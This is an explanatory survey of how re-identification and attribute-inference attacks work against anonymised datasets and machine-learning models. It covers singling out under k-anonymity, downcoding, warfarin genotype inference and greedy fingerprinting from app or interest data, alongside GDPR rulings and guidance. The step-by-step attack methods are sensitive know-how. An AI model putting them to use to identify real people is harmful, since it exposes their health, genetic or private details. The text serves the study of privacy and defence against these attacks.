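Cohen and Nissim compare the attacker's success rate with that of a chance guess of the same weight. In their example, an attacker answers "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist" and isolates someone 10% of the time. If that description fits one American in ten million, a chance guess would succeed about once in 27,000 attempts, so the attacker must have learned a great deal from the release. Subtracting a flat 37% instead would be too generous to the publisher, because one who released somebody's complete row 20% of the time would pass.

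A release is *secure against predicate singling out* if no attacker can do much better than luck. For conditions up to a given weight, Cohen and Nissim require that

success with the release ≤ e^ε × best success without it + δ

where ε and δ are small. They concentrate on conditions of very low weight, for which luck almost never works. Such a condition probably fits only one person in the whole population as well as only one row in the data.

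### Why k-anonymity fails and differential privacy passes

An attacker can see from a k-anonymous table which values each group of at least k rows shares. Publishers keep these values as specific as they can so that the data stays useful, and with many columns, the combined description of each group becomes very specific.

Suppose a table has 40 unrelated numerical columns, and the publisher groups five random people by giving the range of their values, from lowest to highest, in each column. A sixth random person falls inside any one of these ranges with probability 2/3 on average, and inside all 40 with probability (2/3)^40, or about one in 11 million. The five rows fit the description only because the publisher computed the ranges from them.

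The attacker now has to narrow five rows down to one. If the original data include exact birth dates and the table hides them, the attacker can add "born between the 1st and the 6th of the month", which is true of about one person in five. That fits exactly one of the five rows with probability

5 × (1/5) × (4/5)^4 ≈ 41%

For larger groups the figure approaches 37%. The attacker again relies on luck, but only for the last step. Without the table, a condition this specific, which fits about one person in 55 million, would isolate one of 365 people about once in 150,000 attempts.

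Differential privacy prevents this. In its simplest form, replacing one person's row changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose the publisher had swapped the row of one person, Ana, for a random stranger's. The attacker's condition would then not depend on Ana's data, so a condition of weight w would fit her with probability w. With her real row in place, that probability is at most e^ε × w. Summed over the n people in the dataset, this gives the attacker a chance of at most n × e^ε × w of isolating anyone. With ε at 1, 365 people and a condition that fits one person in ten million, that is about one in 10,000, compared with one in 27,000 by luck.

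Cohen and Nissim describe singling out in terms of *overfitting*, which happens when a model matches its training data better than new data. A condition that fits one row in a dataset of 365 but only one person in ten million is overfitted. Earlier work had shown that differential privacy limits overfitting.

### From the theorem to the GDPR

Cohen and Nissim argue that any technique used to make personal data anonymous under the GDPR must prevent singling out, so it must at least pass their test. Since k-anonymity fails the test and differential privacy passes, they urge regulators to revisit the 2014 verdicts, which were nearly the opposite.

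They don't claim that passing the test is enough to make a release anonymous. The test covers neither linkage nor inference, and it assumes that rows are independent random draws, which real data often aren't. Releases that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A single exact count passes the test, but an attacker with somewhat more than log n counts, where n is the number of rows, can isolate a row almost every time. A publisher could also release a secret key computed from part of the data, then release one person's row encrypted with that key. Each release passes alone, but anyone with both can read the row.

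Cohen and Nissim prove that k-anonymity does not always make data anonymous, even when the data are a random sample and the attacker knows nothing about the dataset beyond the release.

The proof shows much less about a particular table. If a hospital publishes only an age band and the first three digits of a ZIP code, each description fits thousands of people in the population, so the attack has no sufficiently specific condition to start from. Even where the attack works, the attacker can't tell whether the final guess has isolated one row, several or none. The EDPB considers a similar attacker, who infers salaries from a staff dataset but gets only one right with significant confidence and doesn't know whose it is. It concludes that this technique is not effective enough to breach anonymity. A publisher could make the same argument about a guess that succeeds 41% of the time.

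Cohen and Nissim anticipate another objection, that k-anonymity prevents singling out by definition because the Working Party's verdicts define the term. They answer that the Working Party offered no mathematical analysis, and that defining privacy as whatever a favoured technique provides has already failed in rules that only require publishers to remove names. The Weld case shows why their answer is convincing.

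### Downcoding and the edX data

Cohen's later paper, *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022), describes attacks that can depend much less on chance. In a *downcoding* attack, the attacker works out some of the detail the publisher removed. The attack exploits software that coarsens values no more than k-anonymity requires.

Suppose a 2-anonymous table includes these two rows:

| Born | District | Job | Smoker |
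|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Harbour | nurse | * |
| 1985 | Harbour | nurse | * |

If both nurses smoked, or neither did, the software would not have hidden the last column, so exactly one of them must smoke. The attacker now knows that "a nurse from Harbour, born in 1985, who smokes" matches exactly one row.

Real groups are usually larger, and the attacker may not be able to work out every hidden value. But Cohen proves that k-anonymity and its refinements may give no protection for some kinds of data, even if the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier. That removes the common defence that k-anonymity failed in the past because publishers overlooked a column. Some k-anonymous tables may still be safe, but any protection depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which publishers leave unstated.

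Cohen also attacked a real dataset of records on nearly half a million students, published by the online-course platform edX. Specialists had made the data 5-anonymous to comply with FERPA, the US law that protects student records. Cohen compared the records with LinkedIn, where people list courses they have completed, and identified three students. Thousands more were potentially vulnerable. The records also showed which courses students had started but not finished, which few people would tell an employer.

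The specialists had made sure that at least five students shared each combination of courses, and that at least five shared each set of personal details within a course. But an attacker who knew both a student's courses and their personal details could still narrow the records to one person. Three matches are too few to estimate how often the attack would succeed, but they show that specialists working under a strict privacy law had released records that an outsider could link to names.

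### Whose ability to identify counts

European courts have also had to decide who must be able to identify the person, a question neither theorem covers. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments, with codes in place of names, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled the EDPS's decision.

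The Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It made three main findings, according to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025):

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so the EDPS did not have to examine the content, purpose or effect of the comments to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data need not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone, even if the sender can.
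- The SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on what the SRB could identify when it collected the comments. What Deloitte could identify made no difference.

According to PPC Land, the ruling requires an assessment from the recipient's perspective. That reading fits the second finding but not the third, and the Court of Justice said the relevant perspective depends on the circumstances.

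The ruling does little to help the advertising company that recognises devices. Deloitte could argue that it had no means of telling who had written a comment, but the advertising company uses its codes to tell people apart. Under the EDPB's definition, it can therefore identify them itself, regardless of what the websites know. That definition comes from draft guidance, and a court could adopt a narrower one.

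### The 2026 guidelines and the Digital Omnibus

The EDPB's draft keeps three tests but renames them No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that pass all three are anonymous. In 2014 the Working Party called for a thorough evaluation of the risks whenever a dataset failed a test, and the EDPB now sets out what that evaluation should cover. For a unique record, the publisher should check whether anyone could use it to single out a person, so the cinema survey can fail the first test and still be anonymous.

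The EDPB's draft also narrows the test for inference. Read literally, the 2014 version could rule out almost any useful statistic, since research usually aims to predict one attribute from others. Under the draft, an inference breaches anonymity only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights and interests, and depends on the data in question rather than on general knowledge. For example, a bank may learn from old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, then apply this to a new customer. The old data can still be anonymous, because they don't include the new customer. To test an inference about someone who is in the data, the EDPB suggests producing the release again without that person's record. If the inference works equally well, it doesn't depend on the record.

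Other parts of the draft are strict. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so a publisher can't rely on a low average risk. The EDPB warns publishers against assuming that nobody will want to identify anyone. A recipient's contractual promise not to try doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of attacks. The public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026.

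The EU's legislators are debating the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks means reasonably likely to identify the person. It would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient had such means.

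The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the Commission's wording went further than *EDPS v SRB*. They read the Court as having found that data can become personal when an organisation passes them to someone able to identify the people concerned. Under the Commission's wording, a company could treat coded records as non-personal while selling them to a buyer who holds the names.

The member states did not accept the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission.

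### Italy's fine on IQVIA

On 23 September 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over a database that the company called anonymous (Hennis, 2026, *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*). The database held health records going back to 2001 on one million patients of 800 family doctors. An add-on to the doctors' software extracted the records, and in return the doctors got their software licence free.

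IQVIA had replaced each patient's name with a meaningless code that never changed. Anyone with access could therefore follow one patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and vaccinations over the years, and see the patient's year of birth, sex and location. The Garante found that this made it possible to single out patients and re-identify them by reasonable means, whether or not IQVIA intended to.

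The company cited a k-anonymity assessment that gave the database a risk value of 3 and rated the risk as low. The Garante answered that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling out. This objection is more ordinary than Cohen and Nissim's, whose attack doesn't depend on the publisher overlooking a column, but both mean in practice that a publisher can't establish that data are anonymous just by naming the technique.

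IQVIA also relied on *EDPS v SRB*, arguing in effect that it was only a recipient of the data, like Deloitte in that case. The Garante disagreed. It held that IQVIA was responsible for the data from the moment it was collected in the doctor's practice, because IQVIA had chosen the add-on, paid the software company and owned the database.

According to Hennis, the decision treated data as personal if they failed any one of the three tests, whereas the EDPB's draft would call for further analysis. That analysis would probably not have changed the outcome for IQVIA, because doctors had typed identifying details into free-text fields that the add-on didn't filter. As a result, the supposedly anonymous database contained direct identifiers for 3,370 patients, 3,080 of them with health information attached. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

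## Measuring inferability: what the data add to a guess

In an *attribute inference* attack, the attacker uses a released dataset or model to guess something hidden about a person, such as a diagnosis. Attribute inference and re-identification can each happen without the other. In the sleep clinic's table, an attacker who knew that Tom Adler was a patient could learn his diagnosis without knowing which row was his. If the clinic had left out the diagnosis column, an attacker could still have identified Ines Moreau's row, but the row would not have shown her illness.

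As Domingo-Ferrer points out, an attacker can be sure only in cases like Tom's, where everyone who fits the known details shares the hidden value. Most attackers can only make a probable guess. Researchers measure inferability by how much better the guess is with the data than without them. The result depends heavily on how they define the guess made without the data.

### The smoker who took no part

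Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, uses a smoker called Mary to explain the difficulty. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, so Mary's insurer, which knows that she smokes, raises her premiums. The study reveals something about Mary's health and costs her money, even if she was never in it. It may also help her by persuading her to quit.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the ideal that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they couldn't learn without it. By that strict standard, the study violated the privacy of every smoker whose insurer learned something about them from it.

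Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that a useful database can't meet a natural version of this ideal. The main obstacle is what the attacker may already know. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the average height of women in Ana's country is told that she is 4 cm taller than that average, and so learns little about her height. If a survey then reports an average of 165 cm, the attacker can work out that Ana is 169 cm tall, whether or not she took part.

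The same trick works for any useful release, because a useful release must tell readers something they couldn't have predicted. As in Cohen and Nissim's example of the encrypted row, someone could encrypt a secret about Ana using that new fact as the key, so that the release makes it possible to decrypt the secret.

In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork therefore proposed the narrower question of how much taking part in a database increases a person's risk. By this standard, the smoking study did not wrong Mary, because its conclusion would have been the same without her.

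### Scores and baselines

Suppose a health app releases a model, and an attacker uses it to guess which users have diabetes. In this example, 90% of users don't have it, and the attacker guesses correctly for 92% of all users. The developer then repeats the test for each user with a model trained on everyone else's records, and the guesses are correct for 91% of users.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
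|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | | 92% |
| Gain over the majority guess | 92 − 90 | 2 points |
| Gain over a model built without the target's record | 92 − 91 | 1 point |

Only one percentage point of the attack's 92% accuracy in inferring diabetes is attributable to the target's own record. Anyone could score 90% by answering "no diabetes" every time, and general patterns in other people's records, such as a link between diabetes and age, add another point.

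Researchers can also measure how an attacker's belief about one person changes. Suppose an attacker thinks Ana has a 10% chance of having diabetes before seeing the model, and a 40% chance afterwards. The odds have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change, because the attacker's best guess is still "no diabetes". But the change in belief doesn't show where the information came from. If a model trained without Ana's record would have raised the attacker's estimate to 38%, her record accounts for only two of the 30 percentage points.

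Differential privacy limits how much a person's own record can add to an attacker's guess about them. Suppose an attacker already knows every record except Ana's. With ε at 1, seeing the model can multiply the odds the attacker assigns to a guess about Ana by at most e, or about 2.7. A probability of 10% would therefore rise to at most about 23%.

Whether an attack appears to reveal a leak can depend on the baseline. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attacker who guesses the sex of construction workers. If 98% of them are men, an attacker who always answers "male" is right 98% of the time. This looks like a serious leak compared with a coin toss, but not compared with the guess anyone could make from knowing that most construction workers are men.

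Francis and Wagner therefore make the baseline as strong as they can. They remove the target's record from the original, non-anonymised data and predict the hidden value from the remaining records, using whatever method works best. No real attacker would have this data, but if other people's records predict the value as well as the attack does, the attack's success is no evidence that the target's record leaked.

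Francis and Wagner's measure also accounts for attacks that work on only a few people, which average accuracy can hide. They rank the attacker's guesses by confidence, then calculate precision and recall at different cut-offs. When they attacked moderately anonymised data, their measure showed a risk in over a quarter of the attacks that were safe according to an older accuracy-based measure.

### Predicting genes from a warfarin dose

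The dispute over trained models goes back to a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect the dose a patient needs, so researchers have published models that predict it from the patient's genes and other details.

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether an attacker could use such a model to infer a patient's genetic variants from their dose. They trained a linear model on 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for comparison. The attacker has the model and knows the patient's dose, some background details such as age and weight, and how common each genetic variant is.

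The attacker tries every possible variant in the model and compares each predicted dose with the patient's real dose. A variant scores highly if it is common and its predicted dose is close to the real one. Suppose that for someone like Ana, the model predicts 20 mg a week with one variant of VKORC1, 30 mg with another and 40 mg with the third. If Ana takes 21 mg, she probably has the first, unless it is very rare.

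These are the approximate results for VKORC1, with all the background details except the genes:

| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common variant | 36% |
| Attack on patients outside the training data | 55% |
| Attack on patients in the training data | 58% |
| Model trained specifically to predict the variant | 63% |

For CYP2C9, guessing the most common variant was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the specially trained model was more accurate.

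Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that warfarin models endanger patients' genetic privacy, since the attack on VKORC1 gained 22 points over the majority guess. Francis and Wagner disagree because the attack worked almost as well on patients who weren't in the training data, so they count a gain of only 3 points.

Three points is the better estimate of what a patient risked by contributing a record. Fredrikson and colleagues had noticed this gap, and it persisted on average when they divided the patients in 100 other ways. But the other 19 points still matter to an attacker who had no other way to guess someone's genes from a dose.

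The study also tested differential privacy. With ε at 1 or below, the attack on VKORC1 did no better on training patients than on others, and it beat the majority guess by only about 5 points. But the noise made the dosing worse. In simulated clinical trials, private models with ε up to 5 increased the risk of death or other serious harm by as much as 26% compared with the usual fixed starting dose.

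### Using a membership test to fill in a missing value

With some models, an attacker can tell whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. In principle, the attacker could use this to complete a partly known record. If the missing value is yes or no, the attacker tests both versions of the record and picks the one the model seems to have been trained on.

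In *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Bhaskar and colleagues (2019) found that this rarely works. They trained one model on records of the places people had visited, with 467 yes-or-no features per person. Their membership test had an AUC of 0.872 on ordinary records, where 0.5 is chance, but close to 0.5 on records that differed from a training record in only a few features. The model was more confident about records it had been trained on, but it was about as confident about near-copies of them.

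They then hid the 15 features that were most informative about the model's output. The attack tried all 32,768 combinations and chose the one that made the model most confident. On average it got about 6.5 of the 15 features wrong, compared with 7.5 for coin tosses. This comparison may overstate the attack's advantage, because always guessing the more common answer for each feature might also beat coin tosses.

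Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) later proved, in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, that an attacker who can't tell a training record from close neighbours can't gain an advantage in exact attribute inference. In tests on eight datasets, attribute attacks had a negligible advantage, even against badly overfitted models. Attackers did better when they only had to guess values close to the true ones, and their advantage grew with overfitting.

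"Advantage" here means an attack's success rate on people in the training data minus its success rate on people outside it. An attack that guesses correctly for 90% of both groups therefore has no advantage. These results are good evidence that including a person's record in the training data does little to help an attacker infer a hidden value from the model, but they don't show that the value is hard to guess.

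### Attacks and ordinary imputation

Survey researchers have long filled gaps in their data by predicting the missing answers from the others, which they call *imputation*. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked whether attacks on models achieve anything more. They trained one neural network on 50,000 US census records, to predict income, and another on 50,000 records of Texas hospital patients, to predict surgical procedures. The attacks then guessed a missing attribute:

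| Method | Gender (census) | Race (census) | Gender (hospital) | Ethnicity (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation, without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Attack using the model's confidence | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| That attack combined with imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

Without imputation, the attack was no better than guessing the most common answer in three of the four columns. The combined attack was usually only one or two points better than imputation alone. Jayaraman and Evans describe the two as similar, which understates the five-point gain for gender in the census data. But that gain could come from patterns the network learned across 50,000 people, without involving the target's own record.

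These attacks used only the model's outputs. Jayaraman and Evans also designed one for an attacker who can observe the network's internal activity. The attacker runs records with known ethnicity through the network and finds the ten neurons whose activity best correlates with being Hispanic, then uses the activity of those neurons to score each new patient.

They also changed the task, because average accuracy says little about whether an attacker can find people with a less common value. The attacker now had to pick, from 10,000 patients in the training data, the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of the patients were. The table shows how many of the 100 picks were right, depending on how many similar records the attacker already had:

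| Records the attacker has | Imputation | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 49% |
| 500 | 39% | 52% |
| 50 | 24% | 47% |

The network is a great help to an attacker with 50 records, who can't learn the patterns without it, whereas 5,000 records are enough to learn them from directly.

The patients' own records still contributed very little. In the hospital data, Jayaraman and Evans found about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation rated as unlikely to be Hispanic but whom the network's neurons identified as Hispanic. When they deleted those patients' records and retrained the network, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed.

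Differential privacy didn't help either, because it limits only what a patient's own record adds. When Jayaraman and Evans retrained the hospital network with ε at 1, the neuron attack still beat imputation by about 22 points for an attacker with 50 records. With 5,000 records, about 49% of the attack's picks were correct among training patients and 48% among others. Access to the network therefore added up to 22 points, while including the patient's record in its training data added about one.

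This also helps explain the warfarin result. Differential privacy isn't designed to hide patterns that hold for the whole population, and it hid the link between dose and genes only when the noise was strong enough to damage the model.

### Groups at higher risk

An attack with mediocre average accuracy may be very accurate for some groups. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, traced much of the difference to how strongly the hidden attribute correlates with what the model predicts. For example, if most high earners in one state are married, but marriage has little to do with income in another, a model that predicts income will reveal more about marital status in the first state.

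An attacker can find such groups without knowing anyone's marital status. For each person whose income is known, the attacker queries the model twice, once with the person listed as "married" and once as "single", and records its confidence each time. In a group where marriage and income are closely linked, "married" makes the model more confident about high earners and less confident about low earners. Kabir and colleagues plot the two confidence scores against each other, fit one line for high earners and one for low earners, and measure the angle between the lines. A wider angle indicates a more exposed group.

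They tried this on 51 groups in census data, one for each state and the District of Columbia. Ranking the groups by angle gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the attacks' actual success, with rank correlations of about 0.9. A ranking based on an outside sample with a different distribution was no better than chance. One attack was right for 63% of people overall and for 73% of those in the most exposed 5% of the data.

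Kabir and colleagues had chosen the census records so that marriage and income were linked more closely in some states than in others. That experiment shows that an attacker can find unequal risk, but not how unequal real groups are. They also used *Adult*, an older census dataset, without adjusting it. There they chose targets by occupation:

| Method (Adult data) | Everyone | Most exposed tenth |
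|---|---|---|
| Attack on the model | 70% | 82% |
| Imputation from a perfectly matched sample | 74% | 82% |
| Imputation from a sample with different patterns | 65% | 65% |

When they combined occupation with three other attributes to choose the tenth, the attack reached 87% and the perfectly matched imputation 78%.

Kabir and colleagues argue that the last row is the fairer baseline, because an outsider is unlikely to have a sample that matches private training data group by group. That is reasonable for measuring what an attacker gains from the model, but any attack looks impressive against a baseline built from a weak enough sample. When they chose targets by occupation alone, good imputation did just as well as the attack, so much of the extra risk in these groups seems to come from patterns that many people share.

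To reduce the inequality, Kabir and colleagues left out training records until the hidden attribute and the model's output were equally correlated in every group. This removed the gap between men and women, and the models stayed about as accurate with two-thirds of the data. With the 51 census groups, it cut the attack's accuracy in the most exposed group from 74% to 63%.

### Harm when the record added nothing

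Jayaraman and Evans point out that a person harmed by an accurate inference has no reason to care whether it came from their own record or from a general pattern. An applicant may lose a job because an employer's software correctly predicts that she has depression, even though she was never in the training data and never had the chance to refuse. Models that predict traits from Facebook likes or from someone's writing can also be used on people whose data they were not trained on.

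According to Jayaraman and Evans, Graham Cormode argued in 2011 that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it allows more accurate inferences about an individual, whether or not that person is in the training data. Others reply that learning general facts is simply science. Jayaraman and Evans accept that reply when the pattern is already public, because an attacker could then make the same guess without the model, but not when the model gives outsiders a pattern they couldn't otherwise have learned.

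Removing a sensitive attribute from the data may not prevent attackers from inferring it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, describes experiments in which attackers inferred race or sex from the explanations. This worked even when the developer had excluded the attribute from both the training data and the inputs, because other features were correlated with it. The survey recommends comparing an attack's results with what can be inferred from those other features, as well as with guessing the most common answer.

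*Robust Privacy* (2026) addresses the privacy of the person whose details someone enters into a model, as in the warfarin attack. Its defence is designed to make a wider range of hidden values compatible with the same answer, so the answer reveals less about that person.

Baselines are still necessary, even though the objection is right about the harm, because they show which remedy could work. If the leak comes from a person's own record, that person can withhold it, or the developer can use differential privacy. If it comes from a pattern the model has learned, withholding one record achieves almost nothing, and the developer has to restrict access to the model or limit what it reveals. None of these remedies helps once the pattern is common knowledge. Insurers already know that smoking causes cancer, so suppressing another study wouldn't lower Mary's premiums, but a law against charging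 smokers more would.

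## When yes-or-no features are enough

A viewing history can show what a person thought of each film and when they watched it, or only whether they watched it. The simpler version is a table of *binary features*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lists of installed apps, visited websites and liked pages fit the same format. Removing times and amounts often protects people very little, even though it makes a dataset look less revealing.

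Binary features are different from binary verdicts about people, such as "unique" or "not unique". A verdict omits the degree of risk, however detailed the data behind it. Someone who shares their details with one other person and someone who shares them with 20,000 others are both "not unique", but an attacker who guesses has a 50% chance of identifying the first and almost no chance of identifying the second.

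Whether yes-or-no features are enough also depends on how many people are in the data. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024) describes a test on random samples of 200 to 8,000 browser users. The average size of an anonymity set grew in proportion to the sample, so it can be scaled up to a larger population. The share of unique users also changed with sample size, but 8,000 people were too few to extrapolate it.

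### What a yes and a no are worth

If 1% of the people in a dataset have a certain app, learning that the target has it provides 6.6 bits of identifying information. Learning that the target doesn't have it provides only 0.015 bits, because that is true of nearly everyone. If the features are independent, an attacker would need to learn that the target lacks about 460 equally rare apps to get as much information as from learning that the target has one.

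A feature that half of all people have supplies one bit whichever way the answer goes. This is how far each kind of knowledge gets an attacker:

| What the attacker knows | Other people expected to match | Chance that nobody else matches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 yeses, each true of 1% | 0.48 | 62% |
| 4 yeses, each true of 1% | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 19 answers, each true of half | 0.92 | 40% |
| 23 answers, each true of half | 0.06 | 94% |

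Rare features are most useful to an attacker who already knows something unusual about the target. They reveal little when the attacker must ask everyone the same questions, because nearly all the answers will be no. A feature held by 1% of people then provides only 0.08 bits on average, so the attacker would need about 235 such features to make 41% of people unique. Nineteen evenly split features achieve roughly the same result.

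### Overlapping interests

Real features are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of people have a climbing app, half of those people also have a second one, and half of the people with both have a third. Knowing that someone has all three leaves about 1,200 candidates out of 480,189. If the apps were independent and 1% of people had each one, the attacker could expect only 0.5 other matches.

González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021), in *Unique on Facebook*, measured this effect among Facebook users. Facebook assigns each user a list of interests, such as "Italian food", that advertisers can target. The researchers collected the lists of 2,390 people who had installed their browser extension, then used Facebook's advertising tool to find how many of 1.5 billion users shared combinations of interests from one person's list.

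The researchers estimated that an attacker would have a 90% chance of isolating a person by knowing either 22 random interests from their list or their four rarest. The median interest belonged to 418,530 users. If interests were independent and all as rare as that, three would leave an average of only 0.03 other people. An attacker needs more random interests than this partly because interests overlap, and partly because an interest picked at random from someone's list is likely to be a popular one, since popular interests appear on more lists.

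The tool never reported an audience smaller than 20, so the researchers extrapolated from larger audiences to estimate how many interests would narrow the audience to one person. They checked the result by running 21 advertising campaigns, each aimed at one of three members of the team. Of the nine campaigns that used 18 or more interests, eight reached only the intended person. An advertiser could therefore single someone out without seeing a dataset. On LinkedIn, a location and five professional skills would single out one user among about 970 million with 75% probability, according to *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023).

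### Choosing which questions to ask

Sometimes an attacker can check only a limited number of features. Apple's iOS 9, for example, let apps built for older versions check for at most 50 other apps on a phone. Gulyás, Acs and Castelluccia (2016), in *Near-Optimal Fingerprinting with Constraints*, studied how to choose the questions. They use this table of six users and four features:

| User | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
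|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| U4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| U6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

U2 has every feature that U1 has, so an attacker who knows only which features U1 has can't tell them apart. The attacker also needs to know that U1 lacks A2. Only U1 and U4 lack A2, and of those two only U1 has A4, so two answers, no to A2 and yes to A4, identify U1. Studies that sample only the items a person has would miss identifications that depend on a missing item.

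In *targeted fingerprinting*, the attacker knows one person's answers and looks for the few that best separate that person from everyone else. Checking every possible set of questions would take too long in a large table, so Gulyás and colleagues use a *greedy* algorithm, which always takes the best next step. To isolate U5, it works like this:

1. U5's answer on A1 matches four other users, those on A2 and A3 match three each, and the one on A4 matches two. The algorithm picks A4, which leaves U4 and U6.
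2. A2 would rule out U4, and A3 would rule out U6. The algorithm picks A2.
3. It then picks A3, and only U5 remains.

In *general fingerprinting*, the attacker asks everyone the same questions and wants to tell as many people apart as possible. The algorithm now counts how many pairs of users each question would separate. A4 divides the six users into two groups of three, which separates 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 pairs. A2 and A3 would each separate 8, and A1 only 5, so the algorithm picks A4 first. Adding A2 separates 4 more pairs, and adding A3 separates the last 2, which makes every user unique.

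Finding the best set of questions is NP-hard for both problems, so no known method is fast on every large table. The greedy algorithm is guaranteed to separate at least 63% as many users or pairs as the best set would, and no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. That guarantee is weak by itself, because if the best questions ruled out all 54,892 other people in a dataset, the greedy ones might still leave about 20,000. Tests on real data provide the evidence that the algorithm works well.

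### Apps, fonts and cell towers

Gulyás and colleagues ran their algorithms on three datasets. The table gives the share of people they could isolate:

| Data | Questions allowed | Chosen for each person | Same for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps of 54,893 phone users | 50 | 93% | over 65% |
| Fonts in 43,656 computer profiles | 10 | 30% | under 0.4% |
| Cell towers visited by 4.4 million people | 100 | not tested | 29% |

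The phone users were easy to isolate because many apps are rare. When the algorithm chose questions for each person, it used an average of 2.3, so a limit of 50 made little difference. Even with two questions, 86% of people ended up in groups of three or fewer. The share who were unique could be lower, because someone in a group of three still matches two other people.

Fonts were less revealing, partly because many computers probably had the same factory or office set-up. Asking everyone about the same ten fonts isolated almost nobody, but adding the available screen size raised the share isolated to 19%. The paper reports that choosing five fonts for each person isolated 30.6% of people, while choosing ten isolated 30.1%. One of these figures must be wrong, because the algorithm keeps its first five questions when it adds more.

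The Tor Browser, which people use to browse anonymously, once limited how many fonts a website could check for, and the font test imitated this limit. In January 2016, the browser's developers replaced the limit with a fixed set of fonts that every copy of the browser uses. This is a stronger defence because a website gets the same results from every user.

In the cell-tower test, a hypothetical attacker puts cameras at 100 places in a city and recognises people's faces. The attacker looks in a pseudonymised phone dataset for the record with the same pattern of visited and unvisited places. In the tower data, 29% of people had a unique pattern for the 100 places, even without the times of the visits.

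### What a zero can mean

U1's zero is useful only if U1 lacks the feature. In real data, a zero may mean only that nobody recorded the feature. The phone dataset came from an app that noted which other apps were running whenever the battery level changed, so it could miss an installed app that the owner seldom opened. On iOS 9, a check beyond the limit of 50 returned "no" even if the app was installed. A Netflix subscriber may have watched a film without rating it.

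The camera attack has the same problem. The phone company recorded a visit only when someone made or received a call or message near a tower, but a camera would also record people who walked past without using their phones. A real attack would therefore identify fewer people than the 29% whose patterns are unique.

An attacker who requires an exact match will reject the correct record if even one of these zeros is wrong. A scoring method such as Fellegi and Sunter's is less sensitive to such errors. Suppose 1% of people have an app, the data miss one installed app in ten, and the attacker knows that the target has the app. Finding it in a candidate's record adds 6.6 bits to the score and failing to find it subtracts 3.3, so one match on an app this rare can offset two missing entries.

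### How many apps identify a person

Achara, Acs and Castelluccia (2015), in *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications*, had already studied the same 54,893 Android users, who had an average of 42 apps each. They found that 98.93% of users had a list of apps that no one else in the data had. They also measured how often smaller combinations were unique, because few attackers know a complete list. A combination of two apps matched exactly one user about 75% of the time, four apps about 95% and six apps 99%.

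These percentages are shares of app combinations, not of users. Achara and colleagues gave every pair of apps found on at least one phone an equal chance of selection, whether one person or thousands had that pair. More than half of the apps appeared on only one phone, so every pair that includes one of them is unique.

This method also gives more weight to people with many apps. The longest list had 541 apps, which make 146,070 pairs, while an average list of 42 makes 861. The longest list supplies about 31,500 times as many combinations of four apps as the average one.

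Other unicity studies pick a person at random, then pick items from that person's record. Achara and colleagues call this biased because it favours popular combinations, and it gave results up to 50 percentage points lower when they tried it on small numbers of apps. But it is better for estimating how exposed a typical person is, because everyone counts equally.

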